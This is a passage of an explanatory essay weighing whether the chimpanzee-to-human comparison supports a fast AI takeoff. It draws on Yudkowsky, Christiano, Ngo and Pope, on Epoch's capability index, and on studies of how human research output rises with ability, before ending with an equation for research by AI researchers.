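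But the brain could also have grown for other reasons. Even with logarithmic returns, the best brain size increases if *k* rises or *c* falls. Cooking may have lowered *c* by making energy easier to get, and life in larger groups with more to learn may have raised *k* by making thinking more valuable. If *k* doubled and *c* halved, the best size would quadruple, which is about the growth that Yudkowsky wants to explain. The inference is therefore suggestive, but it doesn't rule out steeply falling returns.

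Yudkowsky himself says that the chimpanzee-to-human comparison reveals very little about quantities, such as how much more a larger brain achieves with the same algorithms. The fourfold growth in brain size isn't a clear upper limit on what larger brains could bring, because the need for a baby's head to pass through the birth canal constrained brain size. That can't have been the only constraint, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans.

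The inference also combines two kinds of return, the extra ability that comes from a larger brain and the extra children that come from ability. Von Neumann, Yudkowsky's example of extreme intelligence, had only one child. The growth of the brain does refute the claim that each improvement in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, since our ancestors became human without their brains growing a hundredfold.

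### How hard evolution had to work

Yudkowsky's argument from the fossil record relies on intervals of about 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million years from *Homo erectus* to our own species. But years are a poor measure of how much selection each step took, because natural selection may have acted far more strongly on our ancestors' brains as they came to compete more through cleverness.

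Yudkowsky answers with a standard result from population genetics. A mutation that raises the average number of surviving offspring by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a whole population of *N* individuals. If it does, this takes about

2 ln(*N*)/*s*

generations. For an advantage of 3 per cent in a population of 500,000, the chance is 6 per cent and the time is 875 generations. With a tenth of that advantage, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. If each improvement to the brain had brought much less than the one before, evolution would have almost stopped.

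This protects the claim that returns stayed steady, but it can undermine the first premise. Yudkowsky says that if selection on brains did become much stronger, humans are probably separated from chimpanzees by many accumulated improvements, each with only an ordinary effect. The cognitive difference would then be large. Anyone who argues that it is small has to suppose that selection didn't increase very much.

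Yudkowsky also makes an exception for sexual selection. If people preferred partners who seemed slightly cleverer, a tiny gain in ability could have led to many more children. An AI that works out the shapes of proteins gets no such reward for being slightly better.

Another possible distortion is that only intelligent species look back on their own evolution, which may have required very unlikely steps. Yudkowsky compares this to lockpickers who have five hours to open five very hard locks. Most fail, and the few who succeed open the locks at scattered times that don't show which was hardest. Very unlikely evolutionary steps should be spread roughly evenly over the history of life on a planet, and he argues that the few million years from *Australopithecus* to humans are too short to be a plausible example of one.

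Yudkowsky uses the wheel to illustrate what engineers gain from foresight. Freely rotating wheels are very rare in living things because a half-finished wheel is useless. He would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to reach the level of *Homo erectus* and ninety more to reach ours. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain architecture, and he calls human intelligence the icing on the cake of chimpanzee intelligence.

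AI has since developed in a different order. Language models wrote essays and computer programs while robots still struggled with physical tasks that chimpanzees find easy, so engineers reproduced much of what is distinctively human before the abilities we share with chimpanzees. Yudkowsky had allowed for something like this, because chess programs already beat people without thinking as people do. But the order in which evolution reached each ability is therefore a weak guide to the order in which engineers will. The fossil record also ends with humans, so it can show that improvements were still worth having at that point, but not how much the next one would add to research.

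### What evolution selected chimpanzees for

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, questioned the comparison in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He expected takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming influence, to be fast but continuous. He thought the world economy would double within a four-year period before it first doubled within a one-year period.

He argues that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science, technology or the accumulation of culture. It favours whatever helps an animal leave descendants in its present surroundings, regardless of what would help its distant descendants. Passing on knowledge helps the group much more than the individual who does it. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at technology may therefore have been available for a long time. Once circumstances changed and evolution began to favour such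 abilities, progress could be very fast.

Christiano says AI developers have wanted useful systems all along. They should therefore take simple and useful improvements as they appear, so usefulness should rise more steadily. Similarly, a company that has never advertised may double its sales with its first campaign, but it shouldn't expect the same from its tenth.

According to a comment in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, this depends on people having a different goal from evolution, not on their being better designers. Culture is especially good for usefulness, which developers pursue, but not for immediate reproductive success, which evolution pursues.

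*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* raises the objection that human ability rose rapidly even though evolution changes designs in small steps. This suggests that some small design changes produce large gains in ability, and AI developers could come across such changes too. A commenter defends Christiano by replying that evolution may have done little to increase ability until it began to favor it. The rise would then have been continuous, and sudden only in comparison with the earlier period of little progress.

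Christiano's reply is a good argument against a sudden jump in ability, but it still allows for a fast rise. It also helps the chimpanzee argument, because evolution didn't select humans for science either. Our ancestors survived by making hand axes, finding food and dealing with one another, long before anyone did experiments. By Christiano's reasoning, there may be simple changes to a human mind that would make it much better at research, and developers who aim at research directly might find them. His argument is therefore a strong reason to expect steady progress up to the human level, but it gives only weak support to the idea that there is little room for improvement beyond that.

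### How likely a similar oversight is

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, identifies two claims that Christiano's argument depends on. The first is that simple changes would make chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture. The second is that people will keep finding every simple but powerful improvement to their AIs. Ngo was 50 per cent confident in the first claim and 30 per cent in the second, and stressed that these estimates were very rough.

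Ngo considered why other animals lack advanced cultural skills, such as language and teaching. He gave a 45 per cent chance that the main reason is that evolution didn't select for these skills directly, which Christiano's argument requires. He gave a 40 per cent chance that the skills aren't very useful until an animal is good enough at other things, and 15 per cent that they are too complex to acquire before then. Either of the last two explanations would favour abrupt progress, because culture would suddenly become useful or attainable once the other abilities were in place.

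Copying shows how usefulness can rise abruptly. If each learner has a probability *p* of copying a skill correctly, the skill survives on average for

1/(1 − *p*)

attempts, counting the one that fails. With *p* at 90 per cent this is 10 attempts, and with *p* at 95 per cent it is 20. A slight improvement in learning doubles the life of every skill. Ngo cites work by the biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland for this effect. The formula has no one-time threshold in it, since going from 95 to 97.5 per cent doubles the average again. But writing already preserves much of what people know, so a further doubling would probably add less to science than it once added to the making of hand axes.

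Ngo doubts that people will avoid evolution's oversights. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of neural networks, and AI researchers dismissed the networks for years afterward, though today's systems are based on them. Ngo also suspects that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have failed to predict how much it could help an ape.

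A late discovery matters more if insight and computing power are complements. Suppose an insight doubles the results a system gets from each unit of computing power, from 1 to 2. It adds 10 to the results of a system with 10 units, but 1,000 to those of a system with 1,000 units. The longer researchers overlook the insight while computers improve, the bigger the jump when they find it. If insight and computing power are substitutes, growing computing power can make up for missing insights, so progress is smoother. Ngo thought AI had probably moved from substitutes towards complements, though he was very uncertain.

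Developers may also be unable to target exactly the abilities they want. They might train an AI on tasks that are easy to score and hope that its skills carry over to other tasks. Abilities that nobody trained for directly could then appear suddenly, as they did in evolution. However, Ngo noted that an AI can be valuable even when it does only half of a job, because a person can do the rest, while an animal has to do everything for itself. An AI's economic usefulness should therefore rise more smoothly. He concluded that Christiano's argument was plausible but far from fully convincing, and he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

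### Yudkowsky's reply

In a transcript published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky answers the 2018 essay passage by passage. His main complaint is that Christiano treats smooth progress as the default and then explains away the exceptions. Yudkowsky says that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's technology, but have not had 10 per cent of the human effect on the environment or flown a tenth of the way to the Moon. He adds that no earlier cryptocurrency with 95 per cent of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth as many transactions.

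He also disputes how much a change in the target of selection can explain. Evolution selected our ancestors for tasks such as chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, yet the same brains could later build nuclear power plants. Whatever evolution selected for, adding a small number of genes to an ape produced an ability that works across many unrelated subjects. Designs with such an ability are therefore possible, and AI developers might come across one too.

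The human example is convincing evidence that a general ability can come from a modest change in design, and Christiano doesn't need to deny it. But humans already have that ability. To show that there is a comparable step above us, Yudkowsky needs a further kind of generality, and the human example isn't evidence of one. His percentages are also loose. Nobody has measured 95 per cent of the brain's technology, and Bitcoin's success depended on attracting users, which has little to do with how much knowledge an improvement in ability produces.

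Yudkowsky allowed that AI might take a different path from evolution. Developers train most modern systems with gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. In 2021 he thought this method produced shallow skills over a very wide range of subjects, and that the language model GPT-3 was less deeply general than a chimpanzee. He considered it possible that such systems would have large effects before anything more general arrived, but saw no reason to count on it. Widely useful AI did arrive while people were still directing most research, which fits Christiano's picture better but doesn't settle what would happen once a system was better than the best researchers.

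### Learning that died with each animal

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, offers another explanation for the rapid rise of humans. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas. Pope argues that humans had such a moment because of a bottleneck that AI developers don't face.

An animal passes on its genes, but nearly everything it has learned is lost when it dies. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates to what it knows each second. That comes to about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Once culture let people pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, knowledge could advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. Individual brains didn't have to improve suddenly for this to happen.

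Pope says AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into training one large model rather than millions of small models that they then delete. They have no untapped reserve a billion times as large, so he sees no reason to expect a jump like the human one.

The figures are crude because one update in a brain may not be comparable to one change in a population's genes. But the mechanism is plausible and fits the evidence that culture explains much of human success. On this account, culture looks like a one-time gain that AI got at the start, when it began learning from human writing.

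Pope's account fits the training of AI better than its use. A system that spends hours solving a problem may lose most of what it learned when the task ends, unless someone stores its notes or trains a later model on them. The repair that let GPT-5.6 Sol retain its reasoning during a puzzle game removed a very small version of the bottleneck Pope describes, and its success suggests that AI could still gain something from better memory. That gain would come from keeping knowledge rather than from being slightly smarter.

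Pope doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. AIs might speed up AI research or collect data for themselves, for example by running rapid cycles of biological experiments. He expects either to bring a smaller relative jump than culture brought to humans. He says anyone who predicts such a jump has to argue from how AI works, because the human jump had a different cause.

### Smooth or abrupt progress in AI

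Past progress in AI is a more direct test of Christiano's expectation than evolution is. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses a statistical model to estimate each AI system's ability and each test's difficulty. A system's expected score on a test rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability passes the test's difficulty. This lets Epoch compare systems that took different tests, much as Elo ratings compare chess players who have never played each other.

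Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 142.3 for o1 (December 2024). In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), Epoch puts GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 and GPT-6 Astra at 167. The last two are 17 points and about thirteen months apart, or roughly 16 points a year. Epoch found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. Progress therefore sped up once and then stayed roughly steady, and none of these systems scores far above the trend.

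This supports Christiano's view that engineered progress is usually continuous, at least on tests. But an average can hide jumps. If AI went from 0 to 100 per cent overnight on ten tests, each in a different month, the average would still rise by a steady 10 points a month. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, rose sharply within about six months in 2026, while the index continued at about its usual pace.

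The index also measures ability on tests rather than research output. Epoch chose the size of a point by convention, and its model doesn't imply that the step from 150 to 167 brings as much new knowledge as an equal step higher up. Yudkowsky objected that ability and impact don't always rise together, so a smooth index is compatible with his view. A system could cross a threshold that transformed research and still gain only the usual 15 points that year. The smoothness may also partly reflect the steady growth of computing power, which, as Ngo pointed out, can sustain progress between insights.

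## How research output rises with ability among people

The comparison between chimpanzees and humans is a single case, but thousands of human researchers have left records of their output, and some took ability tests before their careers began. People differ from one another far less than they differ from chimpanzees, and they all have language and access to libraries. Their records are therefore better evidence of how a small difference in ability affects research.

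### A few people write many of the papers

In *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*, Alfred Lotka (1926) counted how many papers each author had in an index of chemistry and a table of discoveries in physics. He found a pattern now called Lotka's law, in which the number of authors with *n* contributions is about 1/*n*^*a* of the number with one, where *a* is often close to 2 (Black 2004, *Lotka's law*). Lotka estimated *a* at 2.021 for the physicists and 1.888 for the chemists. If *a* is exactly 2, then for every 100 authors with one paper there are 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten.

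The share of papers written by the most productive authors depends on the maximum number any one author writes. If that maximum is 100, about 6 per cent of authors write ten or more papers, and they account for 45 per cent of all papers. If it is 1,000, the share of authors is still about 6 per cent, but they account for 62 per cent of the papers. Lotka's treatment of his most prolific authors therefore matters, and Bensman and Smolinsky (2017) found that he left out a great many of them when he fitted his line. They also found that statisticians now consider his fitting method unreliable. The inequality is real, but the exact exponent is uncertain. Paper counts are also an imperfect measure of contribution, because a chemist can raise his count by splitting one result into five papers.

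### Shockley's product of abilities

The physicist William Shockley reported in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957) that some researchers publish at least fifty times as fast as others, and he tried to explain the difference. People differ much less in how fast they run a mile or speak.

His explanation was that a paper requires success at several things in a row. The blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* lists his eight: thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write it up, writing adequately, learning from criticism, being determined enough to submit the paper, and persisting with the changes a journal wants. If *p*₁ is the chance of succeeding at the first, *p*₂ at the second and so on, the rate of publishing is proportional to

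*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₈.

Small advantages therefore multiply. Someone who is 10 per cent better than average at all eight publishes about 2.1 times as much (1.1⁸), and someone who is 50 per cent better publishes about 26 times as much. A near-zero chance at any one of them brings output close to zero, so a brilliant researcher who never finishes a manuscript publishes nothing.

The result depends heavily on the number of factors. The physicist Clarence Zener estimated that number from Shockley's data in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (1968). He assumed that each factor is equally likely to take any value between zero and a maximum. The average of each factor is then half its maximum, so with *n* factors the most productive person possible publishes 2^*n* times the average.

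At the Los Alamos laboratory, 161 men had published 258 papers in four years, an average of 1.6 each. With three factors, the maximum should be eight times the average, or about 13 papers, and the three-factor curve closely matched the record. The curve also implies an expected output below half a paper for about 37 per cent of the men, and more than a third had published nothing. Zener found that three factors fitted all of Shockley's examples. This pleased him because he had long told students that research takes curiosity, ability to learn and intellectual vigour, but the curve doesn't show what the factors are.

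The table shows how many times the average a person would publish with the same advantage in every factor.

| Advantage in each factor | One factor | Three factors | Eight factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.10 | 1.33 | 2.14 |
| 50 per cent | 1.50 | 3.38 | 25.6 |

Shockley's model supports the chimpanzee argument by showing how a small lead in ability could become a large lead in output. But an AI that is slightly smarter, meaning better at choosing and solving problems, leads in only the first two of his eight abilities. A 10 per cent lead in both raises output by 21 per cent. The blog's commenters also point out that researchers can compensate for weaknesses by collaborating. A poor writer with good ideas can work with a good writer, so that the weakest factor no longer sharply reduces output.

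### The same curve from equal people

Unequal output doesn't have to come from unequal ability. In *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed this with a theory of cumulative advantage, in which success makes further success more likely. Price says the theory can account for Lotka's law, among other patterns, and includes an inverse-square law as a limiting case.

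A simple game shows how. Every scientist starts with an urn that holds one red ball and one white ball, and draws from it. Red means a published paper, and the scientist puts the ball back with an extra red one. White ends the career. The chance of success is 1/2 at first, then 2/3, then 3/4. The chance of publishing at least *n* papers is therefore 1/(*n* + 1), and the chance of publishing exactly *n* is

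1 / ((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)),

which falls roughly as 1/*n*² when *n* is large. Of 10,000 scientists, about 5,000 would publish nothing and about 100 would publish 99 papers or more, although all of them began with identical urns.

Early success makes later success more likely for a scientist, because it makes it easier to get grants, good students and a post with time for research. Lotka's law is therefore no evidence for steep returns to intelligence, since the same pattern would appear if those returns were zero. To separate ability from accumulated advantage, researchers need a measure of ability taken before the first success.

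### Tested at thirteen

The psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in the United States in 1971. Its participants took the SAT, a test for university applicants, by the age of 13, and those whom researchers followed into adulthood had scored in the top 1 per cent for their age. The top 1 per cent covers a wide range of ability. On the usual IQ scale it begins at about 135, and the top 0.01 per cent begins at about 156, a gap as large as the one between 100 and 121.

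In 2008 Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 1,586 participants after more than 25 years. They grouped the participants by highest degree (bachelor's, master's or doctorate). In every group, people with higher childhood mathematics scores were more likely to have at least one patent or scientific publication. This is evidence that extra ability still matters among people who are already bright enough for the work. Since the pattern held within each group, it can't be fully explained by high scorers earning higher degrees. But high scorers may have gone to better universities, and having at least one patent is a poor measure of how much a person discovered.

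An earlier report on 2,409 participants found that the balance of abilities, which a single score would not show, also mattered. Those who were relatively stronger in mathematics were more likely to earn patents, and those relatively stronger in language were more likely to publish novels.

### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

Scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad give a finer measure of ability among even stronger students. Each country sends up to six teenagers, who attempt six problems worth seven points each. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000 and recorded their doctorates, publications and citations in mathematics up to 2015. The average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 11.

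Comparing people from the same country and year, they found that each extra point was associated with 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. Over 11 points, this compounds to about 33 per cent more publications and 59 per cent more citations. People with a perfect score would have about twice as many publications and three times as many citations as people with an average score. Points on the hardest problems predicted later achievement better than points on the easier ones.

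Much of this gain may reflect who became a mathematician. Only about 22 per cent of participants took a doctorate in mathematics, and each additional point raised the chance by one percentage point, so 11 points raised the chance by half. Participants who went into medicine or banking count as producing almost no mathematics, however able they were. An AI's owner can assign it to research, so this part of the gain doesn't carry over to machines.

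But ability also seems to matter among those who stayed. Agarwal and Gaule compared 145 gold medallists with doctorates to 520 silver and bronze medallists with doctorates, and to about 9,000 graduates of the ten leading mathematics departments. The gold medallists published more than the departments' graduates and were cited more. The biggest difference was that they were fifty times as likely to win the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

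That factor of fifty is a poor measure of how much more mathematics the gold medallists produced. About 0.2 per cent of the participants, or roughly nine people, won a Fields Medal, so the estimate is imprecise. The International Mathematical Union also gives at most four medals every four years, and that limit would hold even if every mathematician became twice as good.

The scores have two further weaknesses, which bias the measured effect of talent in opposite directions. Scores depend partly on luck on the day, which makes the effect look smaller than it is. If half of the variation in scores were luck, the true effect would be about twice as large as the measured one. A high score may also help a career even if it reflects no extra talent, by raising a student's confidence or helping them get into a better university, and this would make the effect of talent look larger than it is. Agarwal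 and Gaule say they can't test this directly.

Participants' home countries mattered about as much as a large difference in score. Those from low-income countries published 34 per cent less than those from rich countries with the same score, about the difference associated with 13 points, and received 56 per cent fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule suggest that the reasons may include weaker universities, the pull of better-paid work, and differences in training or motivation.

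### Finnish inventors

Few people compete in Olympiads, so a study of a whole population is a useful check. In *The social origins of inventors*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2017) combined Finnish income and patent records with IQ scores from the Finnish Defence Forces, which test young men when they are called up. IQ had a larger effect on becoming an inventor than on becoming a doctor or lawyer.

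Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017) quotes figures from a statistical model of who becomes an inventor. IQ accounts for 66 per cent of the variation that the model explains, and parents' education for another 16 per cent. These are shares of the explained variation only, so they don't show that intelligence is two thirds of what makes an inventor. If a model explained 3 per cent of the variation in who invents, to take a hypothetical case, IQ's share would be about 2 per cent of the total. Agarwal and Gaule describe the link between visuospatial IQ and inventing in Finland as significant but relatively weak.

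The share also depends on what else is in the model. An earlier draft, *Living the American Dream in Finland* (2016), attributed 81.7 per cent of the explained variation to the person's own education and only 16.8 per cent to IQ. The two versions needn't contradict each other, because clever people tend to stay in education longer and a model that includes education therefore attributes some of IQ's effect to education.

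### Skill and luck in citations

Test scores don't measure what happens within a career. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least twenty years. They measured a paper's impact by its citations ten years after publication, and found that a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be any of their papers, from first to last. Physicists tend to publish their most cited paper fairly early because they write many of their papers then.

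Their model gives the impact of each paper as

impact = *Q* × *p*,

where *p* is the luck of the project and *Q* is a number that belongs to the scientist and stays the same throughout the career. To test whether *Q* was stable, they calculated it separately for the first and second halves of 823 long careers. In 95 per cent of these, the two values differed by no more than chance would explain.

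Luck matters more than *Q* for any single paper. On a logarithmic scale, the variance of luck is 0.93 and that of *Q* is 0.21, so *Q* accounts for about 18 per cent of the combined variance. A scientist one standard deviation above the middle in *Q* gets about 1.6 times the citations per paper, while a paper one standard deviation luckier gets about 2.6 times. But luck averages out over many papers, while a scientist's *Q* stays the same. Over 50 papers, the variance of average luck falls to about 0.02, a tenth of the variance of *Q*.

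Writing more papers also helps a scientist more when *Q* is high. A scientist with a *Q* of about 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers for the best of them to get 30 citations, on average. A scientist with a *Q* of 10 who writes the same number should get 250 citations for the best one. Writing twice as many papers adds seven citations to the first scientist's best paper and more than fifty to the second's.

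If ability matters, one would expect a stable personal factor like *Q*, and *Q* identified Nobel laureates better than total citations or number of papers did. But Sinatra and colleagues calculated *Q* from citations, so calling it ability would rename the pattern in citations without explaining it. They say its causes are unknown and may include education or the scientist's institution. Skill at choosing good problems would raise *Q* too, because *Q* reflects anything that a scientist does consistently. The sample also leaves out everyone who gave up research early, perhaps after a few unlucky papers.

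### Being first and making a difference

Citations and prizes measure credit, which can differ from contribution. Suppose two equally well-equipped teams work on the same protein, and one finishes in eleven months and the other in twelve. If all the credit goes to whoever finishes first, the first team gets all of it for being 9 per cent faster. Without that team, the world would have had the result only a month later.

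In actual scientific races, a small lead in time brings extra recognition, but not all of it. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied teams that had worked on the same protein structures without knowing it. The teams that came second received about 20 per cent fewer citations and were 18 per cent less likely to publish in a leading journal.

Many discoveries had more than one discoverer. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both worked out natural selection, and inventors in Britain and Germany developed the jet engine at almost the same time, as the Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government* notes. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases. In each case, removing one discoverer would have delayed the discovery, often only slightly, rather than prevented it.

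Exceptional people may still add a lot, even when others make the same discoveries. The sociologist Robert Merton examined about 400 of the physicist Lord Kelvin's 661 papers and addresses and found at least 32 discoveries that others had also made, 30 scientists in all. Any one of these discoveries could have happened without Kelvin, but it took many people to make all the ones he did. This doesn't make him worth 30 physicists, since the others, who included Hermann von Helmholtz, made many other discoveries of their own. Lists of simultaneous discoveries also leave out those that only one person made.

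Researchers who are far ahead of their field can also have little effect if others ignore their work. Gregor Mendel published the basic rules of heredity in 1866, based on his experiments with peas, but biologists largely ignored them until several botanists reached similar results in 1900.

In a 2010 study, the economist Pierre Azoulay and his colleagues tested more directly what a leading scientist adds, by tracking 112 eminent life scientists' co-authors after the scientists died unexpectedly. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and didn't recover. They could replace the star's money or contacts in time, so the lasting loss suggests that they had also depended on the star's ideas.

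A later study looked at the whole fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. Co-authors again published less, but papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by about 8.6 per cent, and these papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Newcomers apparently avoided challenging a field's leaders while they were alive. If so, a star's own papers are a poor measure of what the star adds, because the star's presence keeps other people from writing some good papers.

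These deaths don't show that ability is unimportant, because the scientists who died had power over their fields as well as talent, and the newcomers who replaced them may have been just as able. Competition for posts can also obscure the effect of ability. Agarwal and Gaule cite a study of talented Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States after 1991 and displaced some American mathematicians. Americans who lost posts published less, though they had not become less able.

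### Beyond the best researcher

All of these studies stop at the top of the human range, where a slightly smarter AI would begin. The maximum Olympiad score is 42, for example, and no study has followed the career of someone who could have scored the equivalent of 60. Predicting what such a mind would produce requires extrapolating beyond the data, and very different curves can fit the same data.

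Two invented formulas show the risk. In one, output doubles with each step of ability *x*. In the other, output equals 100/(1 + 99 × 2.03^(−*x*)), which starts almost the same but never exceeds 100. Suppose the best human is at step 3.

| Step of ability | Output if it keeps doubling | Output if it levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 3 (best human) | 8 | 7.8 |
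| 4 | 16 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 92.3 |

No realistic study of people could distinguish between these formulas. Their predictions are still close one step above the best human, but differ by a factor of eleven at seven steps above. Human evidence is therefore a fair guide to a slightly smarter AI, as long as there is no threshold just above the best human, but a very poor guide to a much smarter one.

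The human figures suggest that a slightly smarter AI would bring a worthwhile but ordinary gain in research output. An Olympiad score one standard deviation higher goes with about a third more publications, and a *Q* one standard deviation higher with about 60 per cent more citations per paper. Even a 10 per cent lead in all eight of Shockley's abilities only doubles output. None of these studies shows a gap like the one between a species with science and one without. A defender of the chimpanzee argument has to say that the step from people to a slightly smarter AI differs in kind from the steps between people, in which case these studies don't support the argument either.

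Shockley's model puts a ceiling on output because its factors are chances of success, which can't exceed 1. If an average researcher succeeds at each of the eight stages 80 per cent of the time, a perfect one publishes only about six times as many papers (1.25⁸) from the same number of attempts. The ceiling applies to the number of papers, though, and a better mind might write far more important ones.

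The human figures also come from a world in which outstanding researchers were scarce, and universities competed to give them laboratories and students. Many equally able machines would have to share the same equipment and open problems. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) expects something similar in business, where the supply of genius-level AI may at first exceed demand. Companies that haven't reorganised their work around it would have few frontier problems to give it, so it would largely replace human geniuses rather than add to their work.

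## One better mind against a research community

An AI could produce more research than people by thinking better, thinking faster or running in many copies. These advantages tend to arrive together, because a company that builds a good AI can run thousands of copies, each reading and writing faster than any person. The chimpanzee argument is only about better thinking, so a forecast that relies on speed or numbers needs separate support.

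A hospital with a long waiting list could hire one surgeon who operates twice as fast or two ordinary surgeons, and the list would shrink by about the same amount. A surgeon with better judgement might do little for the list but might save a patient whose illness had baffled everyone else.

### The research equation

Economists often describe research with an equation that combines all three advantages in one number:

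*g* = θ × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β).

Here *g* is the percentage by which a technology improves each year, *A* is its current level, *S* is the number of effective researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. Someone who gets 1.5 times as much done in a year as an ordinary researcher counts as 1.5 effective researchers, whether they think better or faster.

The power λ accounts for duplicated effort, as when ten chemists unknowingly try the same reaction. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.75, they make only 1.68 times as much. β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, the same staff can improve a technology by the same percentage every year, but if β is positive, their yearly percentage improvement shrinks as the technology advances.

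Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for this slowdown in industries, products and firms. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a computer chip about every two years. Keeping that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s. Progress per researcher fell everywhere they looked, and for the American economy as a whole it halved about every 13 years.

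How much harder the ideas became depends on λ. If λ is 1, the next doubling is 18 times as hard as one in the early 1970s. If λ is 0.75, it is about 8.7 times as hard (18^0.75), and the remaining factor of about 2.1 comes from a larger staff duplicating more work.

The decline also depends on measuring progress in doublings. Over about 43 years, the number of components on a chip doubled about 21.5 times, which is roughly a three-million-fold increase. Counted in components, each researcher added well over 100,000 times as many per year at the end as at the beginning. Both measures are only indirect evidence about research output, because neither counts new knowledge.

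Rising difficulty would eventually cancel out a fixed advantage in productivity. An 18-fold increase in researchers over 21.5 doublings means each doubling took about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before. If every chip researcher became 1.5 times as productive, the industry would speed up at first but return to its old pace after about three doublings.

This is good evidence against an endless acceleration but much weaker evidence that people could keep up with AI, because harder ideas slow both down. If people and AIs build on the same published knowledge, *A*^(−β) is the same for both, so it does not affect their relative progress. An AI community that kept its discoveries secret would reach the harder problems sooner, which would reduce its lead but not reverse it.

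### A million researchers and their machines

Suppose there are 1 million human researchers and λ is 0.75, a plausible value that nobody has measured precisely. If 10,000 AIs join them, each 1.5 times as good and ten times as fast as a person, the AIs count as 150,000 effective researchers. The total rises to 1.15 million, and the rate of progress rises by a factor of 1.15^0.75, or about 1.11. The table shows this case and several others.

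| Change | Effective researchers | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 1.00 |
| All the humans become 1.5 times better | 1,500,000 | 1.36 |
| 10,000 AIs join, ten times faster but no better | 1,100,000 | 1.07 |
| 10,000 AIs join, ten times faster and 1.5 times better | 1,150,000 | 1.11 |
| 1 million AIs join, ten times faster but no better | 11,000,000 | 6.04 |
| 1 million AIs join, ten times faster and 1.5 times better | 16,000,000 | 8.00 |

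Speed and numbers account for most of the eightfold gain in the last row. A million fast AIs that thought no better than people would raise the rate sixfold, and better thinking would multiply this by only 1.32. With 10,000 AIs, better thinking adds less than four percentage points.

A single AI that was 1.5 times better than a person and no faster would raise the rate of research by about one part in a million. To match all the humans by itself, it would have to do the work of a million researchers. If it ran ten times as fast as a person, it would still have to get 100,000 times as much done in each hour of its own thinking. The most prolific researchers in Shockley's study published only about fifty times as fast as some of their colleagues.

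The example assumes that the AIs are 1.5 times as productive, so it doesn't show how much smarter they would have to be to be that productive, which depends on the returns to intelligence.

The equation also assumes that enough ordinary researchers can replace a better one, which is true for some problems. If 1,000 researchers each have an independent 0.1 per cent chance of solving a problem this year, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. But if the solution requires a concept that none of them can form, adding more researchers with the same limitation wouldn't help.

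Yudkowsky's claim that no number of chimpanzees equals one human is about problems that require such a concept. One better mind could contribute far more to these problems than the table suggests. But nobody knows how many of today's unsolved problems are beyond every living researcher and how many need only more time.

### Why speed differs from numbers

In the equation, an AI that runs at ten times human speed counts the same as ten extra researchers. Yudkowsky argues that this undervalues speed, because many discoveries have to come one after another. He quotes a software industry saying that nine women can't have a baby in one month. He also points out that Intel could have doubled its research staff to try to produce new generations of chips twice as fast, but never did. He infers that the company expected its largest gains to come from discoveries that depended on earlier ones.

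If everything in a research community ran ten times as fast, including its experiments, progress would also be ten times as fast. The equation gives only a 5.6-fold increase (10^0.75), because in it extra speed counts as extra staff who duplicate one another's work. For a separate community of a million AIs, each ten times faster and 1.5 times better than a person, the equation gives 7.6 times the human rate. Counting speed in full raises this to 13.6 times, though the figure would be lower wherever the AIs had to wait for experiments.

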